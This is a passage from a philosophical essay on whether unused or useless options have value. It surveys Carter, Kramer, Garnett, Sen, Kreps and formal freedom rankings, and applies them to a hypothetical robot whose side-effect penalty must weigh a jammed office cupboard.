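The robot's case is different because it jams the door to save time, not because of any view about whether the staff can be trusted with cupboards. The staff lose the same option whether the manager locks the door, the robot jams it or damp swells it shut, but only the manager's action is disrespectful, because his reason for it treats them as unfit to judge. Garnett's point about reciprocity doesn't apply to the robot either, because that point concerns forcing people to comply for reasons that they reasonably reject. Nobody is forcing the staff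 to accept a view about the cupboard, and they already agree that it is useless.

A good reply to this is that people can be disrespectful through carelessness. A neighbour who drives across your lawn to save a minute is acting as though the lawn were his to decide about, even though he isn't questioning your judgement. Even if a robot can't show disrespect, its designers can. If they knew it would jam doors and set no penalty for jamming useless ones, they decided in advance which of the staff's options counted. A malfunction that nobody could have foreseen would be different.

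The reply succeeds, but it doesn't support a deduction for each lost option. A designer who sets the value at zero because the staff have no use for the cupboard is relying on the staff's own goals, not overruling them about what is good for them. The staff can still complain that nobody asked their permission. But jamming three cupboards without asking isn't obviously three times as disrespectful as jamming one, and a single conversation could have made all three acceptable. Respect also gives designers a reason never to close options because people supposedly can't be trusted with them. Neither this reason nor the reason to ask permission depends on how much freedom the staff have left.

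The respect argument also depends more than the autonomy argument on who or what caused the loss. Wall, who treats autonomy as part of wellbeing and sets respect aside, concludes that whether other people or natural obstacles limit our options matters less to the value of those options than philosophers commonly maintain. That is plausible as a claim about how well off the staff are, because a stuck door restricts them equally whatever caused it to stick.

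### Endorsing what one does

In *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* (2025), Pietro Intropi offers a different reason to value options that people are better off not taking. The argument starts from the hybrid account of wellbeing, which says that something improves a person's life only if it is objectively good and the person endorses it. A swim in the lake may be objectively good, but on this account it adds to your wellbeing only if you have a positive attitude towards it.

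Serena Olsaretti argues that people are unlikely to endorse things when they have no acceptable alternative. Intropi illustrates this with a flight attendant who exercises every week because the airline will take her off flights if she gains weight. Without the rule, she would still exercise, perhaps a bit less often, and would fully endorse exercising. The rule gives her a different motive, which can weaken or destroy her endorsement.

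The flight attendant can still choose not to exercise, though she would lose her job. Intropi thinks the same thing can happen when somebody removes an alternative completely. If a state made it impossible to produce or smoke cigarettes, smoking might become more attractive to some people, who would then be less wholehearted about not smoking. Someone who would happily have stayed at a family Christmas gathering may come to despise it if their relatives lock the door. So there can be a reason to leave people free to do things that are bad for them.

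The psychological premise is the weak one. Olsaretti and Intropi present it as a generalisation about how people tend to react, and both recognise exceptions. Most people would still endorse being alive even if somebody took away their freedom to kill themselves. Raz thinks that satisfying a biological need benefits a person whether or not they endorse it. Intropi therefore accepts that endorsement doesn't give us a reason to protect every freedom in this direct way.

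The cupboard seems to be another exception. Its loss could make the staff less keen on the library only if they resented the loss or started longing for the cupboard, but the example stipulates that they don't mind, and they may not even notice. Intropi considers the objection that endorsement depends on whether people *believe* they are free, so that a guest who wrongly thinks the door is unlocked can enjoy Christmas as much as anyone. He replies that people usually know which freedoms they have, and that a liberal state shouldn't deceive them about this. But people are especially likely to be mistaken about options they never try, and the staff could go on believing that the cupboard opens without the robot deceiving anybody.

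Intropi then gives an argument that doesn't depend on how the loss affects people. Suppose we can see what people do but not what they think of it. If someone exercises when they could have spent the day in bed watching television, we have more reason to believe that they endorse exercising than if they had no alternative. He concludes that people's freedom as such is valuable to an outsider, such as the state. The state could ask people about their attitudes instead, but that would be intrusive. Leaving them with alternatives also lets the public see whether a just society is achieving its aims. This is an epistemic version of the claim that freedom has non-specific value, because the benefit is what somebody can know.

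Intropi says that this argument gives value to any freedom at all, but he seems to go too far, as a simple calculation (not his) shows. Suppose a manager thinks there is an even chance that any given worker really likes the library. If only the library is open, everyone goes there and the manager learns nothing. Now suppose the garden opens, and half of those who don't like the library leave for the garden while everyone who does like it stays. Out of 100 workers, the manager should expect to find 50 in the library who like it and 25 who don't, so the chance that a worker found there likes it rises from a half to two thirds. If the cupboard opens as well, the chance stays at two thirds, because nobody goes into it.

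An alternative is informative only if some of the people who don't endorse what they are doing might take it. Staying in bed with the television easily passes this test. Intropi could reply that the state often can't tell which alternatives would tempt people, so it should leave open as many as it can. That policy is sensible for a state that knows little about its citizens, but it depends on ignorance, as the argument from fallibility does. A manager who knows that nobody would ever choose the cupboard can't learn anything about the library by leaving the cupboard open.

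## Arguments that only the use of options matters

Most arguments for valuing freedom as such give us little reason to protect the cupboard once we know that nobody will use it. Carter's critics would expect this, because they think options matter because of what people do with them. On their view, anyone who looks for a further value in freedom itself will count either the same value twice or something worthless. But the critics start from quite different premises, and one of their arguments, that people can have too many options, fits badly with the claim that only use matters.

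### Is "freedom as such" redundant?

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, and Will Kymlicka, a political philosopher, think we can say everything worth saying about freedom by talking about particular freedoms. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A particular freedom matters because of something it serves or is part of, such as worship, safety or friendship.
2. We can give each freedom full credit for all of this.
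3. Once we have done so, pointing out that it is also "more freedom" adds no further reason to care about it.
4. So we don't need the idea of overall freedom, and losing a freedom that serves nothing is no loss.

Dworkin and Kymlicka can therefore accept that the office's quality score stayed the same when the cupboard door jammed, since the staff lost nothing of worth. Carter again replies that the third step holds only for measures based on the worth of options, which leave out how much freedom people have.

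This reply shows that the amount of freedom is a separate fact, but not that it matters. The number of tiles on the library floor is also a separate fact about the office, and nobody would be worse off with fewer tiles. Carter still needs a positive reason to care about the amount of freedom.

Carter's best reason is that we don't know what people will need, and on this point the two sides are closer than they seem. In the example with ten cupboards, Dworkin and Kymlicka could give each cupboard its expected worth of 5 points without mentioning overall freedom. But we only got that figure by counting the cupboards and noticing that we couldn't tell them apart. Carter can fairly say that the figure depends on the count, though his critics can fairly reply that they have now included the count in the worth of each option.

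Carter draws another reason for keeping the idea of overall freedom from how liberals argue about politics. Suppose someone defends private property on the ground that it leaves people freer than communal property would. This argument works only if we can say how free people are without already assuming that private property is just. If we define unfreedom as the violation of property rights, the defence is circular. Carter calls such definitions "moralized" and credits the point to the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Carter finds moralized definitions both on the left, in Ronald Dworkin, and on the right, in the libertarian Robert Nozick. Since each defines freedom through his own theory of justice, neither can appeal to the value of freedom to show that the other's theory is wrong.

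That is a real drawback of giving up overall freedom, but it gives us little reason to count the loss of the cupboard. We could need a measure of freedom to compare whole systems of property and still think that a single useless freedom makes no difference to anyone's life. Many of the principles that use such a measure are also about how freedom is distributed, and the jammed door shuts everybody out, so the staff are exactly as equal as before. Carter points out that if equality were the only principle, a society where everyone had very little freedom could be perfectly just, so he adds a principle that calls for a certain level of freedom. Someone who accepts the most demanding combination, the greatest equal freedom for all, has a complaint about the cupboard, but someone who wants everyone to have an equal and decent amount of freedom probably doesn't.

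### Traffic lights and religion

Charles Taylor objects to measuring freedom by counting the things that nobody stops us from doing. *A free society* retells his example of two countries. One of them, Albania in Taylor's telling, restricts religion but has few traffic controls. The other, like the United Kingdom, has freedom of religion and many traffic lights. Red lights stop people all day long, whereas a ban on worship affects only those who want to worship, and perhaps only once or twice a week. So by a simple count, Albania might be freer. Taylor thinks this is absurd, and that we can't say how free people are without asking how significant their freedoms are.

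A defender of counting could dispute the numbers. A red light stops a driver at one junction for a minute, whereas a ban on religion takes away every service, religious school and pilgrimage for as long as it lasts, so Albania may not count as the freer country. But this defence is uncomfortable, because Britain would still count as less free if it installed enough traffic lights.

A better reply is to separate how much freedom people have from how good it is. Garnett compares freedom to apples. If two people each have a bag of apples, we can ask who has more, who has the greater variety and who has the more valuable ones. Having better apples doesn't mean having more of them. We can also ask who is better off for apples overall, which may depend on all three. On this view, Albanians could have more freedom while the British are much better off for freedom overall, because their freedom includes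 the freedom to worship. The claim that Albania is freer sounds absurd because we usually hear "freer" as a judgement about the overall position.

So Taylor's example doesn't refute non-specific value, but it does limit how large that value can be. As a rough calculation (not Taylor's), suppose that freedom of religion is worth 1,000 points because of what religion means to people, and that Albania's empty roads give people 10,000 extra small freedoms. If Britain's freedoms are still worth more in total, ignoring the specific value of driving without stopping and of not being run over, the non-specific value of each small freedom must be below 0.1 points.

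This leaves room for a small positive value, but many people think Britain would be better placed even with a million traffic lights, or a billion, and every increase lowers the limit on that value. If no number of traffic lights could make up for the loss of religious freedom, then either small freedoms have no non-specific value or their values don't simply add up. A defender can say that they don't simply add up because each additional freedom is worth less than the one before, and that the total never passes some ceiling. This is plausible because most of us would care more about a second option than about a ten-thousandth. But it also means that losing one useless option hardly matters to people who already have plenty.

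To test non-specific value directly, we would have to vary the number of people's freedoms while holding their significance fixed. Imagine two versions of Britain that are identical except that the second has a permanently red light on a road that leads nowhere and that nobody would ever want to drive down. Most people would probably shrug at the difference, roughly as they do at the cupboard. But we would expect the same shrug from someone who thinks the loss counts for nothing and from someone who thinks it counts for a ten-thousandth of a point.

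The difference between nothing and very little still matters for an AI penalty, because a high enough weight makes the robot avoid even a tiny loss. Lowering the overall weight wouldn't solve this, because it would also weaken the protection for the library. A designer who agrees with Taylor needs to give different options different weights.

### When more options make people worse off

In "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" (1982), Gerald Dworkin argues that an extra option can make people worse off even if they never take it. He rejects the assumption, described in Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin on Choice*, that extra options can never hurt. The reasoning behind that assumption is that people who don't want an option can decline it and be no worse off, while people who want it are better off.

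Some of these drawbacks come from choosing. A longer list takes more time and effort, and the option we end up with may be hardly any better. Others come from responsibility, because once people can choose something, they have to answer to others and to themselves for not choosing it. A parent who picked a bad school out of twelve may feel guilty for years, but would have had nothing to explain if there had been only one school to send the child to.

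Other people may also pressure us to use an option. In Pomona College's notes, a student suggests that a liberal alcohol policy can create unwanted pressure to drink. Pressure can also come from what others conclude when we don't use an option. Suppose employees gain the right to show their medical records to their employer. Healthy employees have a reason to do so, and soon the employer suspects anyone who keeps their records private. An employee who would never have wanted to show her records is then worse off because of the new right.

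Dworkin also uses the point against John Rawls, who held that each person should have the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. Green (2012) explains in *Dworkin on choice* that Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. He thought they could ignore that many people want less liberty than this, since nobody has to use the liberty they get. Dworkin replies that everyone else gets the same liberty too. I may object to a liberty to pollute even if I would never pollute myself.

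*Harmful Options*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples of options that do harm even when nobody takes them. In one, a computer game always shows the player a corridor that offers an easy way through. A player who refuses to use it may still enjoy the game less, knowing at every step that there is an easier path. In the other, a Devil makes someone miserable just by following them around and offering deals they never accept.

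These examples are a problem for Carter only if he thinks more freedom is always better on balance, and he doesn't have to think that. Intropi notes that someone can value freedom and still think that certain freedoms, or too much freedom, have some disvalue, and refers to Carter and Kramer on this point. Carter's distinction between specific and non-specific value applies to disvalue too. Being free to smoke has specific disvalue, because smoking is bad for people. The effort of reading a longer menu is a non-specific disvalue, because any extra dish adds to it. An option can have both non-specific value and non-specific disvalue, and either may be larger.

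The examples are a bigger problem for the claim that only use matters. If options mattered only through their use, the Devil's offers would be harmless. Dworkin's argument is therefore a reply to people who think more choice is always better, but it doesn't support the view that unused options count for nothing. A critic of Carter could retreat to the claim that options matter only through their effects, including effects on people who merely know about them. This view seems more sensible, and it can explain both why someone might be glad to have a spare key they never use and why the corridor spoils the game.

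The evidence on whether extra options make people worse off is mixed. The psychologist Barry Schwartz argues that having many options makes people less happy, and describes how a shop's vast range of jeans turned buying a pair into a day's work. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 studies of "choice overload" in 2010, the average effect was close to zero. More options made people worse off in some studies and better off in others. A later review by Alexander Chernev and colleagues found that the effect depends on factors such as how hard the decision is, how complex the options are as a set, and whether people already know what they like. Most of the research is about shopping, so it is weaker evidence about larger choices such as where to live or whom to marry.

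The office cupboard has none of these drawbacks. The staff don't deliberate about going in, nobody blames them for staying out, and they feel no pressure to use it. Dworkin's argument therefore gives the robot no reason either to jam the door or to leave it working.

It does raise a problem for penalties that deduct something for every lost option, because they assume that losing an option can never be an improvement. Suppose a software assistant removes forty menu entries that nobody uses. The staff now find what they want more quickly, but a penalty that counts entries would deduct for all forty. The assistant could avoid most of the deduction by hiding the entries behind a button that shows the full list. The staff would have a shorter menu and could still reach every entry. So some of the burden of having many options comes from how people encounter them, and we can reduce it without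 taking any options away.

### Freedom as an enabler

Gianfranco Pellegrino gives a more radical reply in *The importance of liberty is not in its value* (2014), arguing that freedom is important but has no value at all. He attributes to Carter a thesis he calls Independence, on which freedom has value apart from the value of the actions one is free to do and apart from any other consequence, and this value gives us reasons to care about freedom. Pellegrino thinks Independence is false because the value of the actions fully explains why freedom matters.

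His alternative is that freedom is an enabler. For example, if I promise to help you move house, I have a reason to help, unless you got the promise by threatening me. The absence of a threat is a condition for the promise to give me a reason, not a second reason to help. Similarly, Pellegrino thinks that some actions are valuable only when people perform them freely, but that freedom adds no value of its own.

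Suppose praying freely is worth 10 points and praying under threat is worth nothing. When someone prays freely, both views count 10 points, and they differ only on whether some of those points belong to the freedom or all of them to the prayer. But they disagree about the total for a person who is free to pray and never does. If freedom has value of its own, she has something valuable that she isn't using. If freedom matters only because it enables valuable actions, hers contributes nothing, because she never prays.

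On the enabler view, options that nobody takes can still matter somewhat. If a visit to the library is valuable only when freely chosen, the visitor probably needs to have had an alternative. The garden is enough of an alternative, and it is still available after the cupboard door jams, so a worker's visit to the library is as freely chosen and as valuable as before. On Pellegrino's view, the staff therefore lose nothing when the door jams.

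The result could be different if the robot had already closed the garden, because jamming the cupboard would then leave the library as the only place open. Even so, an empty cupboard may not be enough of an alternative to make a visit to the library free, and the worker could also stay at her desk. But the case shows that the enabler view would need a penalty that depends on which alternatives remain. There would be no penalty for closing a place as long as an acceptable alternative remained, but closing the last acceptable one could take away the value of everything the staff went on to do. A penalty that deducts the same amount for every lost place would be too large for the earlier closures and too small for the last.

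Carter can reply that much of his case needs only a weaker claim than Independence, which concerns the value freedom has apart from *any* consequence. Even if Pellegrino is right to reject Independence, freedom could still have non-specific value as a means, as money does.

Carter (1999) appeals to our attitudes to support the stronger claim that freedom is valuable even apart from its consequences. He points to a prisoner who is suddenly released and seems to rejoice in being free, not in the freedom to do any particular thing. Someone who accepts the enabler view can instead explain the joy as a response to the huge number of worthwhile actions that have just become possible, far too many to think of one by one. To separate the explanations, suppose the guards unlock the cell and the prisoner finds only a long corridor of empty cupboards. He might be a little pleased, but it is hard to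 believe that he would feel anything like the joy of release. This suggests that the joy depends largely on what release lets the prisoner do.

### Kramer's evaluative weights

Several philosophers try to combine Carter's view that freedom has value whatever its content with Taylor's view that some freedoms count for much more than others.

Kramer's measure, like Carter's, starts with the physical extent of what a person can do. He then multiplies this by evaluative weights, so that more worthwhile freedoms count for more. To keep the measure from becoming a general score for how good people's options are, he bases the weights only on values that freedom as such promotes or is part of. For example, if having more freedom of any kind tends to make people more autonomous, then a particular freedom can get more weight because it contributes a lot to autonomy.

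Carter doesn't see how this limit helps. Even if autonomy is the only value that sets the weights, the weight for freedom to worship still depends on how much that particular freedom contributes to autonomy. So the measure still includes specific value, and Carter objects that Kramer doesn't separate it from the value of freedom as such.

Kramer answers that "overall freedom" can mean either a pure quantity or a quantity partly adjusted for worth, and that Carter begs the question by assuming that everyone must be trying to measure the first. Garnett thinks this answer is too easy, because the two sides disagree about what an *amount* of freedom is, and expecting an amount to be purely quantitative doesn't beg the question.

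This dispute is partly about words, but Carter's complaint also has a practical side. Suppose one robot closes a large, dull storage yard and another closes a small chapel that people love. With suitable weights, both could lose the same number of points. Somebody who saw only the final figure couldn't tell whether people had lost a lot of space they hardly cared about or a little that they cared about deeply. The designer can easily fix this by recording the extent and the weights separately and multiplying them only at the end.

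We can illustrate how weights would affect the cupboard with made-up numbers for the office. We use floor area to represent how much people can do in each place, though Kramer's own measure is more complicated.

| Place | Floor area (square metres) | Weight | Area times weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| Garden | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Cupboard | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 701, and the jammed door removes 1. Since the shortcut earns 0.1 extra reward, the robot will take the long route only if the penalty's weight is above about 70. That threshold was 0.3 when each place counted equally. Most of the increase comes from measuring area. Without the evaluative weights, the total would be 301 and the threshold would be about 30.

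The cupboard counts only because we gave it a weight of 1 instead of zero. Kramer can't easily give a merely useless option a weight of zero, because he holds that any freedom has some value regardless of its content. His view therefore implies that losing the cupboard is a loss for the staff, but a far smaller one than losing the library or the garden. A designer could make the robot protect the cupboard by raising the penalty's weight to 71, but the robot would then lose about 40 points for closing the garden, so it would hardly ever close it for any reason.

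### Garnett's two-part measure

On Garnett's account, a full assessment of someone's position with respect to freedom covers how worthwhile their particular freedoms are, how varied they are, and how many there are. Variety and quantity make up non-specific value, which Garnett keeps separate from the worth of options.

He needs variety because a count can't replace it. Carter had hoped that it could, and argued that twenty-one brands of washing powder don't give us three times as much freedom as seven, because each extra brand lets us do little more than take a different box off the shelf. But Carter also counts combinations of actions, and Kramer noticed that this undermines the argument, because washing clothes is counted again in combination with buying each brand. Carter accepted that his formula was probably at fault. Garnett adds that even a better formula would miss some differences.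 A list of fifty different wines offers more variety than a list of fifty merlots, although drinking a bottle from either list has much the same physical effects.

Garnett's reason for counting options as well as measuring their variety is that judgements of variety depend on how we classify things. Lawrence Crocker observes that someone who can be a baseball pitcher or a poet is freer than someone who can be a pitcher or a shortstop, another baseball position. We agree because we sort careers by what people do in them. If we sorted careers by their first letter, the pitcher and the poet would belong together. That would be silly only because of the interests we happen to share. Someone with very different interests might see variety in options that look alike to us.

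This usually isn't a serious problem. People who disagree strongly about abortion can agree that a choice between contraception and abortion is more varied than a choice between two packets of contraceptives. But a government that wants to avoid imposing its own outlook has some reason not to rely entirely on its own classifications. Simply counting options gives some protection to those that differ in ways the government fails to see. How much weight the count should get relative to variety depends on how strong this reason for neutrality is.

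The office cupboard scores zero for worth, but it adds one to the count and may add a little variety, since it is unlike a library or a garden. Garnett's measure therefore registers a loss when the door jams. The purpose of the count is to avoid taking sides between people who see the world differently, but the staff don't disagree about the cupboard. Nobody values it or classifies rooms in a way that would make it special. The reason for giving weight to the count is therefore about as weak as it could be, and the loss should be very small.

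If a penalty is for many different offices, however, its designer would be classifying options for people with unfamiliar interests, and some of them might care about differences the designer overlooked. A modest weight on the plain count of options makes sense in that case, because it protects against such oversights.

### Freedom as the capacity to pursue one's interests

On another middle position, Carter is right that we can't reduce the value of overall freedom to the value of particular freedoms, but wrong that we can measure overall freedom without moral judgements. This position defines freedom as the capacity to pursue one's interests. How much of this capacity a person has depends on how their options fit together, so we can't measure it by scoring each option separately and adding up the scores. A bus pass and a job offer in the next town may each be useless to someone without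 the other, but having both may change her life.

On this view, we also can't identify the constraints on a person until we know how they affect the person's freedom overall. Defenders of the view apply this to proposals that may be coercive. Suppose a factory owner offers a starving man work at a tenth of the normal wage. The offer adds an option, so if we simply count options, he is freer. But if the owner deliberately bought up all the farmland and left him with no other way to eat, the proposal looks more like a threat. To decide whether the man has gained or lost freedom overall, we have to judge the morality of the circumstances in which the owner made the offer, which requires appealing to values other than freedom.

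Carter's complaint about moralized definitions applies here. If we need a theory of fairness to decide whether the worker is less free, we can't then use his lack of freedom to prove that the owner treated him unfairly. A defender can accept this and say that freedom alone can't settle such disputes. People's interests give us at least some independent evidence, since we can often tell, without first agreeing on a theory of property, that somebody can no longer feed his family.

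Kramer's and Garnett's measures both register a small loss when the cupboard door jams. But if freedom is the capacity to pursue one's interests, the staff lose none of it, because none of their interests depended on the cupboard. The door wouldn't even count as a constraint. Carter, by contrast, would say that the staff have lost a freedom and then ask what it was worth.

The same definition would protect some options that look trivial to other people. If one member of staff needed the cupboard as a quiet place to pray, jamming the door could greatly reduce her capacity to pursue her interests, even if everyone else saw the cupboard as one square metre of empty space. A robot that used this definition would therefore have to know a lot about the people in the building to tell whether it had made any of them less free.

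## How formal rankings treat an option nobody would choose

Economists have studied the same disagreement by asking how to rank opportunity sets, which are the options open to a person at one time, from which they will pick one. In the office, the staff start with {library, garden, cupboard}, and the jammed door leaves them with {library, garden}. A ranking either puts the larger set higher or treats the two as equal. Because economists derive their rankings from explicit axioms, we can find the assumption that makes the cupboard count.

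Carter argues that these rankings measure freedom of choice, which he distinguishes from freedom. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, sets the distinction aside and treats the two as the same, as most writers in this field do. One difference is that in the rankings the staff pick a single place, while Carter's own measure also counted the combination of library and garden. With or without the distinction, somebody has to decide whether an option nobody would pick adds anything.

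### Three axioms that lead to counting

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proposed three axioms for comparing how much freedom of choice different sets of options offer.

1. All sets with only one option offer the same freedom. Someone who can go only to the library has no more freedom of choice than someone who can go only to the cupboard.
2. Two options together offer more freedom than either of them alone.
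3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other, and neither does removing an option from both.

Anyone who accepts all three, and who ranks sets transitively, has to rank them by the number of options they contain.

By the second axiom, the garden and the cupboard together offer more freedom than the garden alone. By the third axiom, this ranking still holds when the library is added to both sides. The library, garden and cupboard together therefore offer more freedom than the library and garden, so the jammed door is a loss of freedom.

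The first axiom lets us compare sets when neither contains the other. The library alone ties with the garden alone, so if we add the cupboard to both, {library, cupboard} ties with {garden, cupboard}. We can turn any set into any other set of the same size by swapping one option at a time like this, without changing its rank. A larger set contains a set of every smaller size and ranks above it, so it also ranks above every other set of that size. The ranking therefore depends only on the number of options.

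Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle", and their theorem is more of a puzzle than a recommendation because its axioms look plausible but its conclusion doesn't. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakens the axioms to find the source of the problem. If a second option can never reduce freedom but may fail to increase it, two rankings are possible, counting and a trivial ranking on which all sets offer the same freedom. If we also drop the part of the third axiom about removing options, we can count up to some limit and then stop. With a limit of two, the library and garden give the staff as much freedom as anyone can have, so the cupboard adds nothing. This resembles the view that people need only an adequate range of options, but it treats two empty cupboards as just as adequate as a library and a garden.

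Foster concludes that the first axiom is the key to the theorem, because it rules out any difference in quality between single options. That is right about the theorem as a whole, but the argument about the cupboard does not use the first axiom. If we gave the library a weight of 300 and the cupboard a weight of 1, then ranked sets of options by their total weight, the ranking would satisfy the other two axioms and still count the cupboard, though for less than the library.

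Someone who thinks only use matters should therefore reject the second axiom, which states that a second option always adds freedom, however useless it is. The theorem gives them no reason to change their mind, because it assumes the claim they deny. Someone else might accept the second axiom because having any choice at all seems important, but doubt that a third option must also add freedom. They should reject the part of the third axiom about removing options.

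### Sen's objection

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objects that a ranking of freedom must consider how good the options are. Foster adapts an example of Sen's in which one set has three options that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and another has three that are "bad", "awful" and "dismal". If we only count options, the two sets offer equal freedom. Sen finds it absurd to separate how much freedom we have from what we prefer. Foster thinks that counting is reasonable when we know nothing about the quality of the options, but that once we know a person's preferences, anyone who defends the first axiom has to explain why we should ignore them.

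Carter and Garnett can reply, as with the bags of apples, that better options aren't the same as more options. But even if Sen is right, the cupboard may still count for something, because his example compares good options with bad ones, while the jammed door removes a poor option and leaves the good ones in place.

A ranking that Sen proposed in 1991 still counts the loss. On this ranking, one set offers at least as much freedom as another if we can pair the options in the second set one-to-one with options in the first that are at least as good. We can pair the library and the garden with themselves, which leaves the cupboard in the original set unpaired, so the staff had strictly more freedom before the door jammed. Foster notes that Sen later tried to avoid results like this by requiring a strict improvement at every level, including the best option. For someone who prefers the library,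 the best option is the same before and after, so on the later definition the original set doesn't offer strictly more freedom.

Another way to combine quality and quantity is to compare the best options first and count the options only to break ties. Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied this ranking in the 1990s. The cupboard then adds some value, but no number of cupboards could make up for a slightly worse library. A robot with similar priorities would leave the door working if both routes earned the same reward, but would jam it for any extra reward, however small. Many people would probably find that sensible, since the robot avoids pointless damage but gives up no reward to protect a useless room.

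### From the best option to possible future tastes

Economists usually value an opportunity set by its best option and call that value the set's indirect utility. If a worker likes the library best, the library, garden and cupboard together are worth exactly as much to her as the library alone. Foster points out a principle behind this approach: if one set is at least as good as each of two others, it is at least as good as the two combined. The library is at least as good as the garden or the cupboard alone, so it is at least as good as both together. Counting options violates this principle because it ranks the library equal to each of the other places but below the two together.

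Indirect utility implies that losing the cupboard is no loss, but also that the worker would lose nothing if the robot closed the garden. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate who would choose civil engineering from a wide range of careers. If we look only at her best option, she would be no worse off if civil engineering were the only career open to her. Even someone who values options only for their use should hesitate to accept this, because Jill may not yet know what she wants.

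Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, deals with this kind of uncertainty by considering people who choose an opportunity set now and one option from it later. They never prefer a set to a larger one that contains it, and they may strictly prefer having both the library and the garden to having either alone. Indirect utility can't explain that preference, since the better of the two places would be worth as much as both. Kreps proved that, given a further consistency condition, we can describe such people as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. A set's value is then the sum of the values of its best option under each possible taste.

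If we write the probabilities of the tastes separately, as the economist Kenneth Arrow later did, the value of a set A is

V(A) = Σ p(s) × (value of the best option in A under taste s)

where p(s) is the probability of taste s and Σ means that we add up the results for all the possible tastes.

We can now work out what one option adds. If the cupboard is the best place under some taste, having it improves the outcome by the difference between the cupboard and the next best place. If it isn't the best, having it makes no difference. So

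loss in V = Σ p(s) × max(0, value of the cupboard − value of the best other place)

with both values taken under taste s. None of the terms can be negative, so they can't cancel out. The loss is zero exactly when, under every taste that has some probability, another place is at least as good as the cupboard.

This nearly matches the definition of a bare option loss, but differs when options tie. Suppose two identical cupboards are equally good for storing a bicycle, and better than anywhere else. Losing one leaves the best available place just as good, but losing both leaves only worse places. A robot that calculated each loss from the original set of places would wrongly count no loss from jamming both doors. It has to recalculate after jamming the first.

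### The same choices for different reasons

Kreps's theorem shows that we can describe people who want extra options *as if* they wanted them for future use, but it isn't evidence that they really do. Suppose that for each place there is one possible taste under which that place is worth 1 point and everywhere else is worth nothing. If we add up the value of the best available option under each taste, as Kreps does, the total is the number of available places. The staff would start with 3 points and lose 1 when the door jams.

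Two people could make exactly the same choices between sets of options, one because she values freedom as such and the other because she thinks any option might turn out to be the only one she cares about. To tell them apart, we would have to ask them, or find out what they would do once they knew what they were going to want.

Foster finds a similar connection between the rankings. He considers all the preferences a person might turn out to have, and counts the options in a set plus any others the set makes unnecessary because, whatever the person turns out to prefer, it contains something at least as good. This method ranks sets by their best option if only one preference is possible, and gives the same ranking as Pattanaik and Xu's count if every logically possible preference is allowed. Much of the disagreement about counting can therefore be seen as a disagreement about which preferences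 to take seriously. The cupboard adds to the count only if we allow for somebody who prefers it to both the library and the garden, and the office example stipulates that nobody plausibly will.

### The office in numbers

Suppose the staff will have one of two goals, each with probability one half, and will learn which one before they choose where to go. The numbers are invented.

| Place | Value under goal 1 | Value under goal 2 | V if the staff lose this place |
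|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Garden | 4 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Cupboard | 1 | 1 | 9 |

With every door working, the staff go to the library under goal 1 and the garden under goal 2, so V is half of 10 plus half of 8, which is 9. Losing the library would lower V by 3, losing the garden would lower it by 2.5, and losing the cupboard would not change it. If we count places instead, each loss takes the staff from three places to two, so all three losses are equally bad.

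The zero loss depends on our being certain about the goals. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a third goal, under which the library is worth 5, the garden 4 and the cupboard 10, and the first two goals share the other 99% equally. V is then 9.01 with the cupboard and 8.96 without it. The loss of 0.05 is 1% of the 5 points by which the cupboard beats the library under the third goal. It is about half of one per cent of V, but if we counted places instead, the loss would be a third.

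Even without the third goal, the cupboard can be useful as a fallback. Suppose the library and the garden are each closed with a probability of 0.1, independently of each other. The cupboard is always open, and having nowhere to go is worth nothing. The staff prefer either of the other places to the cupboard, so they use it only when both are closed. That has a probability of 0.01, and the cupboard is then worth 1 point, so its value as a fallback is 0.01 points.

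This figure depends heavily on the closures being independent. If a single fault closed the library and garden together with a probability of 0.1, the cupboard would be worth 0.1, ten times as much. As with the second staircase, we can't tell whether a loss is bare without considering what else might fail and whether those failures might happen together.

These small losses needn't change what the robot does. If V were on the same scale as the robot's reward and the penalty had a weight of 1, the extra 0.1 from the shortcut would exceed a loss of 0.05 or 0.01. A designer who cares only about whether options get used can accept that the cupboard might one day matter and still let the robot jam the door.

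The calculation also assumes that people know their goal when they choose. In an example from Sen that Foster discusses, Kamala sometimes wants films with dancing and no fights, and sometimes the reverse. One film is worth 5 to her in the first mood and −5 in the second, another is worth −3 and 3, and a third is worth 0 in both. If she knows her mood when she chooses, she will never choose the third film. But if she has to choose in advance and wants to avoid a bad evening, the third film is the safest choice.

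So a person can choose an option that isn't the best one for any of her possible goals. A designer who removed every such option would sometimes take away a compromise that people wanted. The office cupboard, however, is worse than both the library and the garden under either goal, so even a worker who had to decide before knowing her goal would have no reason to pick it.

### Essential options

Clemens Puppe's idea of an essential option lets us leave useless options out when we count. An option is essential in a set if removing it would reduce the freedom the set offers. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu explain that we can identify the essential options by choosing a group of reference preferences and finding the options that are best under at least one of them.

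The reference preferences could be the points of view one person might take, the preferences of everyone in her society, or all the preferences a reasonable person might have. The last is close to the idea of goals that anyone plausibly has. In the office, the library is best for goal 1 and the garden for goal 2, so both are essential and the cupboard isn't. Puppe and Xu also require that an option that isn't essential in a small set stays inessential when we add more options. If the cupboard is useless to people who have a library and a garden, it won't become useful when a café opens.

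To compare two sets, Puppe and Xu combine them, find the essential options in the combined set, and see which of the original sets contains more of them. In the office example, the sets before and after the door jams each contain two essential options, so they tie.

This rule can lead to a cycle, although it seems like an attractive middle position because it counts options but ignores useless ones. Consider three buildings, in an example adapted from Puppe and Xu. The first has three small reading rooms, one quiet, one bright and one warm, and each is best for some readers. The second has a garden and a gym. The third has only a library, which is quieter, brighter and warmer than any of the small rooms. The reading rooms beat the garden and gym by three essential options to two, and the garden and gym beat the library by two to one. But the library beats the reading rooms by one to nil,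 because once people have the library, none of the small rooms is best for anybody.

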